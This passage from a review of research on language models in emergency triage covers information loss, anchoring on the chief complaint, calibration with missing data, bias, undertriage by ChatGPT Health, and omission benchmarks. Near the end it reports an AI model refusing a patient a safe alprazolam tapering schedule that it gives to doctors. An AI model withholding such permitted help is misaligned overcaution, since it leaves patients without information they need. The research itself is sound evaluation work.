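An LLM could therefore improve on current practice even if it sometimes fails to ask about a risk factor. To find out, researchers would have to compare which risk factors nurses and models ask about in similar patients. None of the studies above did this in an emergency department.

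### Facts lost between the patient and the prompt

A nurse may ask about blood thinners and get a clear answer that never reaches the model. The conversation can pass through speech recognition, a note, a summary and a record search before it becomes a prompt. Any of these steps can lose the answer, so the chance that it reaches the model is the product of the chances that each step passes it on.

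Suppose, for illustration, that the nurse's note records an earlier clot 70% of the time, a summary keeps it 97% of the time, and a search finds it 90% of the time. The clot would then reach the model in 0.70 × 0.97 × 0.90 = 61% of cases. A perfect summary would raise this only to 63%, but getting nurses to record the clot 90% of the time would raise it to 79%. Improving the language model's own step may do little if most omissions happen earlier.

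An ambient scribe works from what people say aloud, so it can miss a fact that nobody mentions. If the nurse reads the medication list on a screen and the patient nods, the scribe has no speech to transcribe. Speech recognition can also lose a word that someone did say, which is a real risk at the accuracy of the Hong Kong pilot.

A summary can also omit the risk factor. In the San Francisco study, 47% of GPT-4's summaries omitted something clinically relevant. That figure counts omissions of any relevant fact, so it isn't the chance of omitting a particular one, such as a blood thinner. If each visit involved 20 relevant facts and GPT-4 dropped each one independently about 3% of the time, about 47% of summaries would omit at least one. The actual rate for a medicine could be higher or lower than 3%.

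Counting omissions also gives the same weight to leaving out warfarin as to leaving out an old knee operation. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) propose classifying the errors in LLM-written summaries and, more importantly for triage, separately assessing how much harm each could do.

Even a careful summary can omit a fact that becomes important later. A summary of a visit for knee pain may reasonably leave out a clot from ten years ago. If the patient returns with chest pain and the model receives only that summary, its input will omit the clot, even though nobody made an obvious mistake. The same can happen at a handover, when a clinician mentions only what seems relevant at the time.

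Searching the patient's record can also miss the risk factor, because retrieval-augmented generation usually selects passages that resemble the question. A search about a nosebleed may find notes on earlier nosebleeds but miss a cardiology letter that lists warfarin for an irregular heartbeat, because the letter never mentions the nose. The model receives only the passages that the search returned, so it cannot tell whether the record contains nothing else relevant or the search missed something.

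### How a blank field looks to a model

When a database field is empty, the software that writes the prompt usually skips it and lists only the recorded values. *Mind the data gap* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) compares this with stating in the prompt that the value is missing. It shows both versions of the prompt for a 42-year-old hospital patient. One goes straight from phosphate to troponin, while the other adds lines for four missing tests, each followed by "Not measured during observation window". One of the four is the INR, a blood test that shows how strongly warfarin is slowing clotting.

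There was reason to expect that marking the blanks explicitly would help. In an experiment cited by Kobayashi and colleagues, LLMs compared two short texts and failed to recognise what had been deleted from one of them, but did better when a placeholder marked the gap.

The researchers gave ten LLMs the laboratory results of 5,000 patients from a public hospital database and asked them to estimate the probability that a patient would stay more than seven days, die in hospital or be readmitted within 30 days. Each model received four kinds of prompt, which either skipped missing results or listed them as missing, with or without an instruction to consider why a test might be missing. The main measure was calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients it gives a 30% risk will have the outcome.

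A simple statistical model made better predictions when its inputs showed which tests were missing, so the blanks contained useful information. The LLMs did not use it consistently. Writing out the blanks and adding the instruction improved GPT-OSS 20B's estimates for long stays but worsened its estimates for deaths. Qwen 3 14B's calibration error rose by more than 50% when the prompt drew attention to missing data. Larger models tended to benefit more, but most of these differences were not statistically significant. Results from a second hospital in New York were similar.

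It may seem odd that more information can make predictions worse. Kobayashi and colleagues explain it by splitting the change in error into two parts:

change in error = change for an ideal predictor + change in the model's distance from the ideal

The first part is never positive, because an ideal predictor can ignore whatever doesn't help. The second part can be positive if the model interprets blanks incorrectly, or if longer instructions make it less accurate. When the second part exceeds the benefit from the first, the model does worse with the blanks written out.

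The paper includes an answer from GPT-OSS 20B about the 42-year-old patient. According to the answer, doctors routinely check the INR of anyone on warfarin, so the missing test suggests "no anticoagulation therapy or bleeding risk". That is a fair inference for a patient who has been in hospital for 48 hours, though it could fail for someone on a newer blood thinner such as apixaban, which doesn't require INR checks. It would be baseless at the triage desk, where nobody has taken blood yet.

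A label that says only that a value is missing can therefore lead a model to the conclusion it should avoid. The model also needs the reason the value is missing, just as a reader of the nurse's notes needs to know whether a patient denied an earlier clot or was never asked. Kobayashi and colleagues tested laboratory results, not questions about history, so it remains unclear how a model would handle a line such as "blood thinners: not asked". It might suggest asking, or it might proceed as if the answer were no.

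## When the model has the fact but does not weigh it

A fact can be in the prompt and still have no effect on the answer. Suppose the nurse asks the man with the nosebleed about blood thinners, and the transcript records that he takes warfarin. The model should then put him at level 2. If it still answers level 4, asking the question made no difference. Tests on simulated triage interviews suggest that models often fail this way. In short written cases, they can also make the opposite mistake and let one striking detail outweigh everything else.

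### A triage interview in five stages

Srirag and colleagues tested whether a model's triage level improves as an interview goes on. They used software to turn 425 records of real emergency visits into conversations between a nurse and a patient, averaging about 20 turns. The records included roughly equal numbers at each ESI level. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50 conversations to check that the results did not depend on simulated conversations.

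Six models first gave each patient an ESI level based on the full records. They then read the conversations in five stages and gave a new level after each one. The first stage was the opening four turns, in which the patient gives the chief complaint, and each later stage added a quarter of the remaining turns. If the models used what they read, their agreement with the recorded level should have risen from stage to stage.

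The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, the same squared-error measure as in the tests on real records:

kappa = 1 − (average squared error / average squared error expected by chance)

The chance figure is the score the model would get if it assigned the same levels to patients at random. If patients are spread evenly over the five levels, a rater who is one level off for a quarter of them and right about the rest scores about 0.94. A model that puts everyone at level 3 is never more than two levels off, but it scores 0 because it does not separate urgent patients from the others.

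| Model | Full record | First four turns | Whole conversation | Model chooses when to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.280 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.295 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.016 |

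All six models did much worse with the simulated conversations than with the records, and giving them the rest of the interview did not help. Agreement rose slightly for GPT-5.5 and fell for the other five, but only the declines for the two Qwen models were statistically significant.

For the last column, the models could at each stage give a level or wait for more of the conversation. This part used a random sample of 50 simulated conversations, and three clinicians did the same task. The best model reached 0.295, while the clinicians reached 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. Most models usually answered after a quarter or half of the turns that followed the complaint, and the clinicians tended to wait longer. Waiting would probably not have helped the models much, since they did no better when they had to read to the end.

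All six models undertriaged patients at level 1 and put many of the least urgent patients at level 2 or 3. Their ratings also agreed with each other far more than with the recorded levels, with an average kappa above 0.7 at every stage, so a second model would often repeat the first one's mistake.

The gap between models and clinicians may be smaller with real patients. In the conversations that clinicians wrote, the models reached between 0.48 and 0.63 by the end, though the true value for the best model could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.83. The three clinicians did not rate these conversations, so the gap there is unknown. They were also co-authors of the paper, and none had worked in an emergency department for more than two years. Still, their high scores on the simulated conversations suggest that those conversations contained the information needed for a good answer.

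### Deleting parts of the interview

Srirag and colleagues tested which turns mattered by removing or moving parts of the conversations and rerunning the models. Removing the first four turns lowered kappa at the first stage by 0.03 to 0.21. When they moved those turns to the end instead, agreement returned to roughly its original level once the models reached them.

Removing later turns made almost no difference. When the researchers cut the first half of everything that followed the complaint, no model's kappa at the end of the conversation changed by more than 0.011.

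The researchers conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint, meaning they assign a triage level based on the patient's opening words and barely adjust it afterwards. Doctors are prone to anchoring too. If a patient reports a nosebleed and mentions warfarin ten turns later, an anchored model would keep the level it assigned for the nosebleed alone.

This explanation fits the smaller models better than the strongest ones. By the end of the conversation, removing the opening turns had no statistically clear effect on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 or Gemma 4 31B, probably in part because the later turns also reveal the complaint. When the researchers asked the models to work out the complaint from those turns alone, the answers were fairly close to the original. The tests show that no single part of the interview mattered much for these three models, but they don't show that the opening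 decided everything.

The tests also removed blocks of turns regardless of their content. Many blocks may have contained nothing that should change the triage level, and a kappa calculated over 425 patients hardly changes if a deletion matters for only a few of them. Removing a single decisive fact, such as the warfarin, would test more directly whether a model uses it.

### Finding a fact and using it

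The models might have ignored later turns because they noticed nothing important in them. To check, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to list the warning signs in everything after the first four turns. The categories included abnormal vital signs, dangerous symptoms, and long-term risk factors such as insulin-dependent diabetes. In the simulated conversations, both models identified an average of 3.8 warning signs for patients at level 1 and 1.8 for patients at level 5. In the conversations written by clinicians, the averages were 5.0 and 0.8.

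The models can therefore find such facts when someone asks for them. Agreement between two models does not prove that they found every important fact, but the difference between urgent and less urgent patients is in the expected direction.

The researchers then looked at the probability that a model gave to the correct level, using a measure called surprisal:

surprisal = −ln(probability of the correct level)

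Surprisal is 0 if the model is certain of the correct level, and it rises as the model gives that level a lower probability. Guessing evenly among five levels gives 1.61. In the simulated conversations, average surprisal rose between the first stage and the last for all four models that the researchers could measure. Qwen 3.5 9B's average rose from 2.22 to 2.96, which corresponds to a drop in probability from about 11% to 5%. The measurements did not cover Claude or GPT-5.5.

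Srirag and colleagues infer that the models extract the evidence but fail to integrate it into the decision. Their results are consistent with this, but surprisal can also rise because a model becomes more confident in the same wrong answer, leaving less probability for the correct one. Gemma 4 31B had the largest rise in surprisal, 1.82, while its kappa barely changed. This looks more like growing confidence than a change in its answers. In the conversations written by clinicians, surprisal fell for the smaller Gemma model.

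Either explanation is a problem for a triage nurse, because a model that has read the whole interview may look better informed and be more confident than one that has read only the complaint, without being more accurate.

In the main runs, the models had to answer without any extended reasoning. The researchers also tried three other methods:

- turning on the model's own reasoning mode
- telling the model to extract the important facts, including other illnesses and medicines, before applying the ESI rules
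- taking a majority vote of five answers

On complete simulated conversations, turning reasoning on and instructing the models to extract facts each lowered agreement for all six models. Claude's kappa fell from 0.346 to 0.289 with reasoning on and to 0.263 with the instruction to extract facts. There were exceptions elsewhere, such as on the first four turns of the clinicians' conversations, where GPT-5.5's agreement rose from 0.522 to 0.692 with reasoning on. Still, a designer cannot assume that telling a model to consider the patient's medicines will make it weigh them properly.

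### Whether models update as physicians do

Medical schools can use a script concordance test to measure how someone weighs a new fact. The test describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis and adds one piece of information. The test taker rates how much more or less likely the diagnosis has become, from −2 to +2, and experts' answers serve as the reference. For example, a student might judge how much an earlier clot raises the chance of a pulmonary embolism in a breathless patient. This judgment is an informal version of choosing a likelihood ratio.

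McCoy and colleagues gave such tests to LLMs in *Assessment of large language models in clinical reasoning* (2025). *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models did considerably worse on them than on ordinary multiple-choice questions, and consistently worse than expert clinicians. Knowing medical facts and judging how much they matter for a patient seem to be partly separate skills.

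Mehandru and colleagues extended the method to 194 cases based on real emergency notes. Each case had three to five possible diagnoses, and new evidence, such as a scan or laboratory result, arrived in steps. After each step, a model rated how the evidence affected a diagnosis and ranked the possible diagnoses. Two emergency physicians gave their own ratings, and a third settled their disagreements.

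The eight models' agreement with the physicians' ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.69 on a version of kappa that penalises large errors less heavily. These are reasonable scores for a hard task, since the two physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. The physicians agreed better on the final ranking of diagnoses, with a correlation of 0.77. The best model's correlation with their consensus was 0.63.

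The models improved greatly when the prompt included a physician's explanation of what the evidence meant. With explanations for every step, GPT-5.2 in its Thinking mode put the correct diagnosis first in 88.1% of cases, up from 70.1%. This suggests that the models had trouble judging the evidence even when they had all of it. But some of the explanations nearly gave away the answer. One stated that abdominal tenderness makes pulmonary embolism the least likely diagnosis.

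Accuracy also fell as evidence accumulated within a case, which the researchers attribute to early errors carrying forward. This explanation is less convincing because seven of the eight models were more accurate when they rated the evidence step by step than when they received it all at once. If early errors were the main problem, giving the models everything at once should have helped. The evidence in the later steps may have been harder to interpret.

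The models' answers were also highly consistent. GPT-5.2 always moved a diagnosis up its ranking when it rated the diagnosis as more likely, and down when it rated it as less likely. A clinician reading such an answer will find no contradiction in it, even if the model has misjudged the evidence.

### When written reasoning made predictions worse

Reasoning modes did not help with this task either. GPT-5.2 Thinking was no better than the ordinary GPT-5.2 at updating, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked diagnoses slightly worse with its reasoning mode on.

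A larger study, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Emergency Department Revisit Predictors* by Chen, Luo and colleagues, found a clearer decline and looked for the cause. Models had to predict whether patients discharged from Stanford's emergency department would return within 30 days. The test set had 17,488 visits, 16.45% of which led to a return. The models received an extensive record for each visit, including earlier diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results and previous emergency visits.

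The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of high-risk predictions that were right and the share of returning patients the model identified. Claude 3.7 scored 0.3755 in its standard mode and 0.3217 with reasoning. Labelling every patient high risk would score about 0.28, only slightly below the reasoning mode. An older machine-learning method that used only structured data scored 0.4614.

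Reasoning changed 4,891 predictions, 4,813 of them from low risk to high risk. Only 542 (11%) of those 4,813 patients came back, so reasoning mostly added false alarms. That rate is lower than the return rate for all patients, partly because the standard mode had already flagged many of the patients most likely to return.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse the written reasoning. In about 88% of the cases where reasoning wrongly raised the risk estimate, the model had put too much weight on chronic illness and a complicated history, and too little on reassuring facts such as normal tests and no earlier visits. Where reasoning helped, the model had often identified an abnormal laboratory result that nobody had treated. No clinicians checked this analysis, so the percentages are rough.

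Here the models gave risk factors too much weight, whereas in the triage interviews they seemed to give later facts too little. In both cases the difficulty is judging how much a fact should change the answer. Many emergency patients who do not return also have a chronic illness, so its likelihood ratio for a return visit may be close to 1. A written explanation that lists five such illnesses can sound convincing even if they hardly change the odds.

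Claude 3.7 is now an old model, and predicting a return visit is different from judging urgency. A false alarm about a return visit is usually less harmful than undertriage. Still, the result shows that a longer explanation is not evidence of a better decision.

### One detail that outweighs the rest

Models can react much more strongly to a single fact when the case is short. *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, a Mount Sinai preprint by Nadkarni, Omar and colleagues (2026), used 100 cases written so that one diagnosis was the most probable. The researchers then added one detail to each case, such as a journey or an occupation, that suggested a less probable diagnosis. Both diagnoses were among the four possible answers, with or without the detail.

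The researchers compared 22 models with 47 clinicians and medical students on 21 of the cases. Without the detail, both groups chose the less probable diagnosis at most about 2% of the time. With it, the clinicians chose that diagnosis in 27.8% of their answers and the models in 84.9% of theirs. Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose it in 59.4% of theirs.

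These 21 cases overstate the effect. Across all 100 cases, the same three models chose the less probable diagnosis 22.6% of the time without the detail and 50.7% with it, an increase of 28 points, compared with 59 in the 21 cases. The researchers had also turned off the models' reasoning modes.

This test has a bigger problem when applied to emergency care. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and muscle pain for five days, and the added detail is that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago. The researchers count a common respiratory infection as correct and malaria as wrong. A respiratory infection may well be more probable, but malaria can kill if treated late, and his trip is a good reason to test for it. A triage tool that ignored the trip because it did not change the most probable diagnosis would be dangerous.

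The same concern applies to the preprint's remedy, an instruction to favour common causes and treat vivid details as indecisive unless they materially changed the probability. With this instruction, the three newest models chose the less probable diagnosis in 25.6% of the cases with the detail, compared with 73.5% when they were instructed to avoid missing rare or serious illness. The first instruction improved the score, but the researchers had removed every case in which the detail made the other diagnosis the most probable one. The test therefore does not measure how often the instruction would make a model dismiss a risk factor that matters.

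Models overreact to one detail here but barely respond to half an interview in the triage study, and the format could explain much of the difference. A detail stands out in a case of a few sentences, especially when one of the four answers matches it. In a conversation of 20 turns, it is surrounded by much more text, and the ESI levels give no hint about which fact to consider. Nobody has yet tested the same risk factor in both formats.

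### Tone, sex and stigma

Some details should not affect the decision. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical cases to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the description more emotional or more hesitant. Five models and ten physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral.

On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the language became more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

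A rewrite might have accidentally changed a case's medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the cases where most physicians gave the same answer before and after the rewrite. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average, and two other models lost 13 or more. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but selecting cases by the stability of their answers favours them in this comparison. The models are also fairly old, and the cases came from sources such as Reddit posts and dermatology exam questions rather than emergency records.

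Zhang tested 32 details about patients' circumstances by adding a favourable or unfavourable version of each to the records of 220 past emergency visits. About three-quarters of the details produced a significant difference in the ESI level that gpt-4o-mini assigned. For example, the model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater urgency. White patients in the data were more likely to come by ambulance than Black patients at the same level, so the model could put White patients ahead in the queue even when the record didn't mention race.

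Not all of these shifts are mistakes. One of the details was a discharge from hospital within the past two weeks, which could reasonably make a nurse more cautious. The preprint also tested only one small model. The most worrying result is that some details moved the triage level in the same direction whether they were favourable or unfavourable. Zhang did not test whether the same happens with blood thinners, but if it does, writing "takes no blood thinners" could move the level in the same direction as writing "takes blood thinners".

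Training on a hospital's own data may not remove such bias. In *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on real emergency data, then changed only the patient's sex in the triage notes. The models rated women as less severely ill than men with the same clinical details. The models probably learned this from past human decisions. If so, a model that agrees more closely with the hospital's nurses would also copy more of their bias.

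Another experiment judged models against what later happened to patients. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes the study, which Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center published in npj Digital Medicine. They paired patients using records from two US hospitals. In each pair, both patients looked equally ill on arrival, but only one later got worse. Several models chose which patient to prioritise. The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who would get worse and asked the models again, making 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail.

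With neutral clinical information, the models picked the right patient more often than chance. Labelling that patient a frequent user of the emergency department turned the models away from them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. The rates varied widely between models, but the frequent-user label had a harmful effect in every model and data set. Stigmatising wording increased harmful shifts by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points compared with a neutral description of the same history. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

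The label matters because frequent visitors often have serious illnesses. A man with a stent may come in with chest pain six times in a year, and his notes may describe him as a frequent visitor each time. The label may make a model less cautious about sending him home, when the stent should make it more cautious. Jarrett and colleagues recommend that hospitals check any triage model against the outcomes of their own past patients, and test how it responds to such labels, before it influences care. Their experiment compared two patients at a time rather than ranking a full waiting room, so the effect on actual waiting times is unknown.

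## When the model sees the danger but recommends too little

A model can describe a danger correctly and still advise too little. For the man with the nosebleed, it might explain that warfarin makes bleeding harder to stop and then assign level 4. In the simulated triage interviews, the models replied with only a digit, so their answers did not show whether they had recognized the danger a fact implied. When a model also explains its answer, a reader can compare the danger it describes with the action it recommends.

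### ChatGPT Health and the asthma attack

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, made this comparison for OpenAI's consumer health tool within days of its launch. They wrote two versions of 30 clinical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included measurements such as laboratory results and vital signs. They tested each of the 60 versions in 16 contexts, producing 960 responses. The contexts varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers to care.

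Every prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence figure and one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide the right letter. They accepted only one letter for half of the vignettes and two neighbouring letters for the other half.

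In four of the vignettes, D was the only acceptable answer. In 33 of the 64 responses to these vignettes (51.6%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. But the four vignettes cover just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. During peer review, the researchers added four emergencies with more typical signs.

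| Emergency | Undertriaged with measurements | Undertriaged without measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Aortic dissection | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Across all six conditions, the undertriage rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because the asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 errors.

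The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The patient has low oxygen, slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood, and a peak flow (the fastest speed at which they can breathe out) well below their best. Fast breathing normally lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that the patient is tiring and may soon be unable to breathe adequately. One answer described the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but then noted that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences" and recommended a visit within 24–48 hours.

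Some answers also named early or mild ketoacidosis but did not recommend the emergency department, even though mild ketoacidosis needs emergency treatment. All 16 answers based on symptoms alone did recommend it. The blood results confirmed the danger, but they also included normal potassium and kidney function, which some answers cited as reassuring.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model recognises emergencies with classic signs but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is progressing. The asthma answers fit this explanation, but comparing two conditions with four is weak evidence for it. The researchers also tested the typical emergencies more than two weeks later, when OpenAI may have been running a different version of the model.

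Normal laboratory results also coincided with the loss of a separate safety feature, a banner with a crisis line. In one scenario, the patient had suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. The banner appeared with all 16 answers when the vignette included only symptoms, and with none when it also included normal results. Across seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, however, the banner followed no consistent pattern, so laboratory results don't fully explain when it appeared.

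ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. It averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for incorrect ones, and it did not predict which answers to the same vignette were correct.

### When someone plays down the symptoms

A relative's reassurance does not explain the missed emergencies. In the vignettes with a single right answer of C or D, 13.4% of ChatGPT Health's responses undertriaged the patient when someone had minimised the symptoms and 17.9% did when nobody had, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

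The comment had a clear effect only on the borderline vignettes, where the physicians accepted two letters. In these vignettes, the model's recommendation differed from its recommendation for the basic version of the case in 13.3% of responses with the comment and 3.3% without it. But only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and just 3 of the 480 borderline responses recommended less urgent care than the physicians considered safe. The comment made borderline advice less stable, but this study gives little reason to think that it often made the advice unsafe.

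### Exam questions and patients' messages

The prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. One of the journal's reviewers objected that patients don't write this way and that a free-text answer might be more nuanced. Such an answer might tell the asthma patient to see a doctor tomorrow but go to the emergency department tonight if the inhaler stops helping. The letter C leaves out the advice about tonight. The same reviewer pointed out that most of the 16 contexts hardly changed the answers, so the study contains far fewer than 960 separate tests.

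Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their vignettes were complete and clearly written, so real patients would probably get worse advice. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using a model did worse than the model alone. But in a real conversation the model can also ask questions, so it isn't clear whether the test overstated or understated how well ChatGPT Health would perform in use.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a partial replication with five other models, because ChatGPT Health was not available in the researchers' region. The models answered 17 scenarios once in the original exam style and once as ordinary patient messages with no required answer format. Two LLMs then converted the free-text answers into letters and agreed on 94.7% of them. The preprint concludes that the format contributes to the measured failures,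 which is a good reason not to apply the 52% to everyday conversations. The replication doesn't show that ChatGPT Health would have sent the asthma patient to the emergency department, and its result depends on how the two LLMs interpreted hedged advice.

The objection matters less for triage nurses, because the ESI also requires a single level. A model that gives good advice in a long answer but assigns the wrong level would still put the patient in the wrong place in the queue.

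Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that real-world triage will be the decisive test. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he adds that human clinicians currently perform better at it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* lists medication safety among topics for follow-up work. That work could show more directly whether the tool acts on a risk factor such as warfarin.

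### Overtriage of minor problems

ChatGPT Health also recommended too much care. When the right answer was to stay at home, 64.8% of its responses recommended seeing a doctor or going to the emergency department. The rate was 95.3% when the vignette gave only symptoms and history, and 34.4% when it included measurements. Most people at home don't have laboratory results, so the rate in ordinary use may be closer to 95.3%.

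Across the vignettes with one right answer, the tool overtriaged in 24.8% of responses and undertriaged in 9.0%. An unnecessary appointment in two weeks does little harm, but in 21.9% of responses to cases that needed a doctor within 24–48 hours, the tool advised going to the emergency department immediately.

Making every recommendation more cautious would therefore be a poor solution. Raising each one by one level would correct all 33 missed emergencies, but it would also send patients to the emergency department in the 123 responses that had correctly advised a visit within 24–48 hours. The tool needs to distinguish the asthma attack from those cases, and a general instruction to be careful cannot guarantee that it will.

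### Chest tightness and known heart disease

In another example, the model mentions an earlier diagnosis but recommends too little in response. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reproduces part of a message from a simulated patient who sometimes has chest tightness, sleeps badly and feels more anxious when caring for their parents. The patient takes metoprolol for ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, and asks whether the problem is really anxiety.

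The model's answer began by describing the symptoms as very consistent with anxiety. It then mentioned the heart disease, warned against missing a medical cause, and advised emergency care for new or severe chest pain, breathlessness, fainting or cold sweats. Clinicians confirmed that this was a mistake because the answer put anxiety first and delayed the urgent safety advice.

The model mentioned the risk factor, and each sentence in the excerpt is defensible on its own. But the model left the patient to decide whether chest tightness counted as "new or severe chest pain". Someone who already suspects anxiety could easily decide that it did not. A normal pulse would also be weak reassurance, because metoprolol is a beta blocker.

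The clinicians' verdict is still open to question. They describe the tightness as new, but in the published excerpt the patient says only that it happens "sometimes". Known heart disease makes prompt assessment reasonable either way, but the need for an ambulance depends on when the tightness began, whether it is getting worse and whether it is present now. A safer answer would have put these questions before any discussion of anxiety.

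In a second example, a patient's seizures had increased from about once a month to once or twice a week. The model called this a red flag and advised contacting the neurologist "today or tomorrow". The clinicians wanted the patient to contact the neurologist that day or go to the emergency department. The disagreement is over perhaps a day.

Both cases come from Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues' *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025). They had one LLM play the patient and another the doctor, then used LLM judges to find mistakes and turn them into short test cases. At least one of two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated 74.1% of the mistakes in patient safety and triage, compared with 48.4% of all mistakes. Medical experts confirmed only 211 of the 299 cases they checked.

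The researchers then tested 12 models on the confirmed cases. In the urgency and triage category, the best models answered three of nine questions correctly, and six models answered none correctly. These scores are not general error rates, because the researchers kept only cases that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had already answered incorrectly, and they rewrote some easier cases to make them harder.

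Mancoridis and Hitzig also tested whether a model can recognise that its own reasoning is incomplete. A model first wrote a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning, then judged whether anything was missing. On average, the models did no better than chance. Some may have failed to write incomplete reasoning in the first place, because the reasoning in one published example looks fairly complete. Even so, a model's approval of its own triage advice is weak evidence that the advice includes everything the patient needs.

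### Missing recommendations in specialist consultations

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of omitted recommendations. Its benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 main cases based on real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which primary care doctors sent written questions to specialists. These outpatient questions are usually puzzling but not urgent, so the results don't measure performance on emergency visits.

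For each case, eight LLMs proposed actions, such as ordering a test, starting a medicine or referring the patient. Physicians merged the duplicates and checked that the remaining actions were plausible, which left 4,249 options. Three board-certified physicians then rated each option from 1 to 9. An answer was expected to include every option rated 7 or more, and leaving one out was an error of omission. Recommending an option rated 3 or less was an error of commission. A rating of 1 or 9 meant the error could cause severe harm, and the benchmark counted an error as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

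The current version reports results for 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the weakest system was safer, though its rate of such cases was still about two-thirds as high.

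A model can recognise a danger and still recommend the wrong action, as one published answer shows. A woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the reaction severe but recommended going ahead with the next infusion, with protective medicines and closer monitoring. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the infusion and involving the cancer specialist and an allergy specialist first. Gemini's recommendation is both an error of commission and a failure to protect the patient, so the two categories can overlap.

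The percentages describe potential harm if someone followed an answer exactly and did nothing else, but a doctor might add an obvious follow-up test without being told. The grading software also often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. The share of omissions is therefore probably an upper estimate of how often a competent reader would be misled.

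NOHARM gives overtriage less weight than an emergency department would. An unnecessary emergency referral can count as an error, but the physicians rated only medical harm to the patient and ignored costs and crowding.

### More detail for a doctor than for a patient

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether models withhold useful information when a patient asks the question. The benchmark has 60 scenarios and scores the harm from what an answer omits separately from the harm from what it states. Forty-four of the scenarios form 22 pairs, each with one version written as a patient's question and the other as a doctor's consultation.

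In one pair, the patient has ten days' supply of alprazolam left, and stopping the drug suddenly after long use can cause seizures. The patient's psychiatrist has retired and a new one is not available for six weeks. Claude Opus refused in all five graded responses to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When the question came from a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule every time.

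Across five models, the average omission score was 0.38 points higher for patients than for doctors on a scale from 0 to 4. However, Claude Opus 4.6 assigned those scores and was also one of the models tested. Gemini 3 Flash, the benchmark's main judge, found an average gap of 0.22 points. It also provided an independent score for Claude Opus, the model in the most striking example, and found almost no overall difference (0.06 points).

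The two judges also disagreed about what counts as an omission. Among the responses both judges scored, Claude Opus 4.6 found omission harm in 551, and Gemini 3 Flash found none in 477 of those. Two physicians scored 100 responses with Gemini's scoring guide, and each agreed with Gemini at least about as well as they agreed with each other. The disagreement therefore seems to come mainly from the guide, which gives a low harm score to any refusal that directs the patient to usable help. That score may be reasonable if the patient can get the help, but too lenient otherwise.

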